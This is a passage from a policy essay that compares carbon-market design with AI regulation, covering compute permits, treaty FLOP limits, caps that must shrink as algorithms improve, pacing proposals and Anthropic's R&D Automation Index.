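Conservative baselines helped more. CDM officials capped the waste rate they would credit at 3%, and later at 1%. With a 1% cap, the factory in the earlier example would earn about 1.2 million credits instead of 3.5 million, and it would gain nothing by producing extra waste. An AI regulator could similarly assume the worst plausible value until a developer proves otherwise. A company that claimed its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, but had evidence only for 80%, would get credit for 80%.

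Governments also excluded whole types of project. New Zealand stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in December 2012, and the EU did so after April 2013. This removed the reward for destroying the gas as well as the reward for making extra. HFC-23 emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its members to capture and destroy the gas. Destroying HFC-23 was so cheap that requiring it was probably the better policy from the start. Regulators could treat basic AI precautions the same way, by requiring every frontier developer to protect its model weights instead of giving permit discounts to those that do.

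The output floor may be the most useful idea to borrow from banking. Compute is a cruder measure than a capability test, as standard risk weights are cruder than a bank's own models, but it is harder to manipulate. A regulator could require close scrutiny of any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. A model trained with a lot of compute would then face scrutiny even if its test score was suspiciously low, and an efficient model trained with little compute could still face it if its score was high.

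Incident reports need different treatment because the regulator wants companies to find more problems. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. AI regulators could do the same and punish companies more severely for hiding an incident than for having one.

It is still unclear whether carbon credits can be fixed. The Cambridge researchers want to keep the forest market but issue far fewer credits at a higher price, and certify them only after comparing the protected forests with similar unprotected ones. OGN's *Carbon offset markets face systemic failure after 25 year review* reports a less hopeful assessment by Joseph Romm, Stephen Lezak and Amna Alshamsi, who blame fundamental flaws in how most offset programmes work. Even independent evaluators can disagree about what would have happened without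 the projects. When two groups assessed the same 26 forest projects, one judged 10.5% of the credits to be real and the other 18.5%.

A tax or cap on total emissions avoids much of this trouble, because no one has to know what a factory would have emitted otherwise. Credits for reducing AI risk would bring the problem back. To reward a developer for preventing an attack, a regulator would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the developer's safeguards.

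## Can AI have caps, budgets or targets without a unit tied to harm?

Several groups have proposed limits on AI compute. Like a cap on emissions, these limits would need no baseline. The groups can say what they would count, but not how much harm a given limit would prevent.

### Permits for compute

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would use compute and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would set a total for all such runs over a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could resell them. Part of the revenue could pay for auditors and testing in countries that are short of both.

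The risk multiplier in this scheme lets a developer with better safeguards do a larger training run, and probably build a more capable model. Suppose two developers each hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP, a careful one with a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one with a multiplier of 2. The careful developer can train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the careless one with only 5 × 10²⁵. The two runs pose the same risk only if the better safeguards exactly make up for the fourfold difference in compute, and nobody has the measurements to check that. Christoph also expects trading to move compute to its "highest-value uses", but the developer willing to pay most may be the one planning the most dangerous model.

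*AI Cap-and-Trade* would limit the compute companies use to run their models, with the aim of improving efficiency, not safety. It estimates that a typical chatbot answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a model with 500 billion parameters. The paper also describes how carbon markets give out free permits. For example, grandfathering gives each company permits for a fraction of its past emissions, while benchmarking bases permits on the company's output multiplied by a standard amount of emissions per unit of output.

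Suppose a regulator applied benchmarking to a company that answers a billion questions, and allowed 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer. The company would receive permits for 6 × 10²³ FLOP but need 8 × 10²³, so it would have to buy permits or improve its software. If it halved the compute per answer and answered twice as many questions, its total use would stay the same while its allowance doubled, and it would have permits to sell. The scheme would reward the company for its efficiency even though it might also be answering twice as many questions from fraudsters.

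The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap the production of robots and compute, and auction permits to build them. Citizens share the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits and treats the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a universal basic income. Companies would find it harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would have to pay before building anything.

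According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A uses these permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Slower growth could give safety researchers and everyone else more time to adapt, and might well reduce the danger. But a government that knew output had doubled as planned wouldn't know how likely a disaster had become.

### Why treaty limits differ a thousandfold

Drafts of international agreements take a blunter approach and cap the size of any single training run. The United Nations (2025) lists the technical reasons for basing such agreements on compute, including that frontier AI requires it and that inspectors can detect its large-scale use.

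Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. People could keep using existing models.

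*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a less strict ceiling. Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre), would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the figures.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above |
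|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The strictest limit is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The loosest limit is ten times California's threshold for frontier models.

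This range probably exists because there is no agreed relation between compute and harm that could be used to set the level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They choose a low limit because they think setting it too high could be disastrous. Someone with the same evidence who worried more about losing useful AI could reasonably choose a higher limit.

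But the proposals also have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Miotti and Aguirre both propose a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves room for progress under licence. They also limit how fast a group of chips may run, and these limits allow very different rates of progress. At Miotti's 10¹⁹ operations a second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and at Aguirre's 10²⁰, about four months.

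Carbon budgets also vary with the goal. Raising the temperature limit from 1.5°C to 2°C would add roughly 1,100 billion tonnes to the remaining 130 billion, before any adjustment for other gases. But that difference clearly comes from a decision to accept another half a degree of warming. Scientists can state separately how uncertain they are about the warming per tonne.

Suppose two governments agreed to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below one in 10,000. They would have no accepted way to convert that probability into a cap in FLOP, so one could set its cap at 10²⁴ and the other at 10²⁷. Different goals may explain some of the differences between the caps in the treaty drafts, but agreeing on a goal wouldn't eliminate them.

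Governments would also have to agree on what counts towards the limit. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing every computation whose result, if different, could have changed a model's output. That would include the training of an older model that wrote training data for a newer one. The rule is thorough, but it would require records from every company involved.

### A cap that has to shrink

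If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit that holds capability constant after t years is

limit after t years = limit now ÷ 3ᵗ

The regulator would have to cut a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by two-thirds every year, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the yearly cut would have to be five-sixths.

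An AI regulator would have to tighten a compute cap just to keep the most capable permitted model from getting better, because developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute. Governments, by contrast, tighten a carbon cap to reduce future warming. Steelmakers may learn to make more steel for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, but that doesn't make a tonne cause more warming.

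By the same calculation, the thousandfold range between the treaty drafts amounts to several years of efficiency gains. If efficiency tripled each year, then in a little over six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. If it grew sixfold each year, this would take less than four years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit, using a broad set of capability tests. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model needs only 4 × 10²⁴ to reach a score that used to take 10²⁵. The panel could lower the limit to 4 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ if it wanted a safety margin. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want the tests themselves to be the limit, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. But their revisions have a similar weakness, because they would hold a test score roughly constant without establishing how dangerous a model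 with that score is.

A lower limit is also harder to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

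An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. The table below assumes that developers achieve 40% of this speed and that the limit starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Years after the agreement | Limit if efficiency triples yearly | Chips in a hidden facility | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 29 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 32 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 107 days |

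In three years, inspectors would go from looking for large data centres to looking for shipping containers, and faster chips would make their job harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep tracking newly made chips because few companies can make them, but that finding chips already hidden may become impossible. They can't rule out that a concealed facility with 10,000 or more chips already exists.

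Ordinary devices could eventually become a problem as well. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which no government could arrange secretly. After three years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the same model would take only 0.2–0.4% of them. Plan A might extend its permits to consumer chips if their production nearly doubled.

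A cap might speed up these gains, because a developer that can't buy more compute has a stronger reason to use what it has efficiently. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American limits on chip exports may have had this effect in China, where DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Faster gains are a success for a scheme meant to promote efficiency, but under a safety cap they mean the regulator has to lower the limit sooner.

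Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict both large training runs and research into better algorithms, and verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This is much more intrusive than a carbon cap, which leaves engineers free to look for better ways of making steel.

### What would "pacing" pace?

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to talk about pacing progress instead of stopping it. Employees of AI companies asked for tools to do this in their open letter in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Evaluators can start work without a measure of pace, and Anthropic committed itself to that step alone. To coordinate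 their pace, however, companies have to agree on what they are slowing down.

Governments haven't yet chosen a quantity either, judging by press reports. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Axios reported a few days earlier that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the US also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. None of these arrangements sets a limit, though they could help governments negotiate one later.

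Compute growth is the easiest to control, but a limit on it doesn't account for better algorithms. If governments let compute only double each year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. Capability scores include the effect of better algorithms, and a government could cap the best score's yearly rise at a set number of points. But a developer can't know a model's exact score before training it. Changes in the pace of progress are also hard to detect quickly without false alarms, as Ho and colleagues' simulations showed.

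Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures something closer to what many people fear, AI speeding up its own development. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

A share has a clear zero and is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure the amount of research. Suppose a company has 1,000 research projects and AI leads 260 of them. If the company expands to 2,000 projects and AI leads 520, the index stays at 26% although AI leads twice as many projects. The index could also rise simply because the company cancelled projects led by people. At 100%, it couldn't rise further, however fast research became.

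Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If the law set a limit on the index, a company could lower its score by putting a human researcher nominally in charge of work that AI was leading. Other companies would need to define "leads" the same way before anyone could compare their results with Anthropic's.

The index would work better as a trigger for review than as a limit. For example, a government could require an outside evaluation of a company's controls once AI led half of its research. The government wouldn't need to know how much danger each percentage point adds, only that the shift from mostly human to mostly AI research deserves a careful look.

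### Buying time without measuring risk

Christoph responds to complaints about crude measures by arguing that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all." American legislators chose a ten-million-ton cut in sulphur dioxide without an exact calculation, and it still reduced pollution. But they knew that sulphur dioxide was harmful and that cutting it would reduce the harm. The case that a compute cap is better than nothing is weaker, because a cap could also slow research that makes AI safer or helps people defend themselves.

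A more persuasive argument for a cap is that it can delay dangerous abilities even if nobody can measure the risk. Suppose one such ability requires R times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If governments hold compute at today's level, effective compute grows only threefold a year.

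| Effective compute needed for the dangerous ability | Time without a cap | Time with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 11 months | 2.1 years |
| 100 times today's | 1.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times today's | 2.8 years | 6.3 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, but the cap multiplies the remaining time by about 2.3 in every row, because the multiple is log 12 ÷ log 3 and doesn't depend on R. A government could therefore have a good reason to adopt a cap without knowing where the danger begins. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the multiple falls to about 1.8.

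The calculation assumes that the cap doesn't change how fast algorithms improve. People who broadly agree about the danger disagree about this assumption. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one participant argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would do little good. Another estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of compute, in which case a cap would slow that progress too.

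If the cap slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, reaching the 1,000-fold level would take about 13 years instead of six. If scarce compute instead raised them to sixfold a year, it would take less than four. A third participant thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases.

How much time a cap gains also depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they could enforce it worldwide.

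Even so, five extra years could be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control advanced AI, but worth much less if they made little progress. People would also wait longer for any medicines and other benefits from more capable AI. Without a measure of risk, a government can estimate how long a delay might last, but it can't show that the delay does more good than harm or decide when it would be safe to end it.

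### Rules that need no total

Much safety regulation works without limiting a total. Airlines, for example, don't have a national budget of crashes to trade among themselves. Regulators can instead use a trigger to decide which products to test, require a licence for each product, or set a standard that every company must meet.

A compute threshold is good enough for deciding which models face extra requirements, as the EU's rules show, provided that regulators keep revising it. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed even 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2030.

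Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A law could identify these companies partly by how much they spend on AI research and development, then require them to protect their model weights, assess dangers and explain their safety practices. These duties could cover work that never becomes a product, such as using a powerful model internally to design its successor. The number of companies is also likely to grow more slowly than the number of models, since one company can train many. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It uses compute to identify frontier developers and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

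A rule based on spending would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, so a regulator would still need a way to examine models from companies the rule doesn't cover. A company's size is also a better guide to how much it can afford to spend on safety than to how dangerous its models are.

Each approach can work to some extent without a common unit of harm, but loses something.

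| Approach | What it can still do | What it loses without a common unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable permits | Limit total compute | Any assurance that a trade leaves the risk unchanged |
| Absolute limit on training runs | Delay more capable models | A way to calculate the limit from an agreed goal |
| Pace limit | Slow down one measure of progress | A way to tell whether the slower pace is safe |
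| Trigger | Pick out models for testing | A way to add up the risk from models below the threshold |
| Licence | Examine one system in detail | A consistent standard for very different systems |
| Required safeguards | Set minimum precautions | A way to compare the harm prevented with the cost |
| Duties on large developers | Cover research and internal use | A way to tell whether total risk is rising |

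The last loss is easy to miss, because a regulator can still check whether every company complies with the law. Suppose ten companies each run a million AI agents and meet every standard. Three years later, they still meet every standard but run 100 million agents each. Their safeguards may have improved enough to offset the risk from the extra agents, but the compliance reports wouldn't show whether they had.
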